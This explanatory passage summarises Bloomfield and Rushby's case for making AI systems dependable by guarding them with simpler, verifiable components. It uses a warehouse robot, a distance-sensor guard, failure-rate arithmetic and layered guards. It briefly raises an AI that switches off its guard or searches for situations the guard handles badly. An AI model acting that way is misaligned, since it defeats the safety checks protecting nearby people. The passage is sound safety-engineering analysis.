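Bloomfield and Rushby assume the opposite, that nobody will be able to prove much about the AI itself. They describe three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can avoid faults, tolerate faults by correcting errors before they cause a failure, or manage failures so that they do little harm and the system recovers. Avoiding faults is the main method in aviation, but Bloomfield and Rushby think AI is too opaque for it. They rely mostly on tolerating faults, with simpler components guarding the AI.

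Engineers already do this with ordinary software whose origins they can't check, which they call "software of uncertain pedigree". In the warehouse, a guard could be a distance sensor and a few lines of code that cut the motor's power whenever anything is within 3 metres. The engineers could test the sensor and prove the code correct without knowing how the AI chooses its route. The guard would still work with a new version of the AI, provided that version could not switch the guard off or drive faster than the guard was designed for.

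A guard can make the robot much safer. If the AI steers towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails once in a million times when it is needed, a collision happens about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers could confirm the guard's failure rate with about 3 million successful trials, whereas testing the whole robot to the same standard would take 3 billion hours. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which is plausible for a robot that makes occasional mistakes but not for a system that searches for situations its guard handles badly.

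Guards also need an exact requirement to detect when something is going wrong, and many can't work without AI. The warehouse sensor stops the robot for a cardboard box as well as for a person, so a robot that has to pick up boxes needs a guard that can distinguish the two, probably using a camera and a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is often unavoidable. They suggest guarding the first guard with a simpler one, and so on until the last is a conventional component that engineers can fully check. In the warehouse, this might be a limit on the motor that keeps the robot too slow to injure anyone, even if the camera's model mistakes a person for a box.
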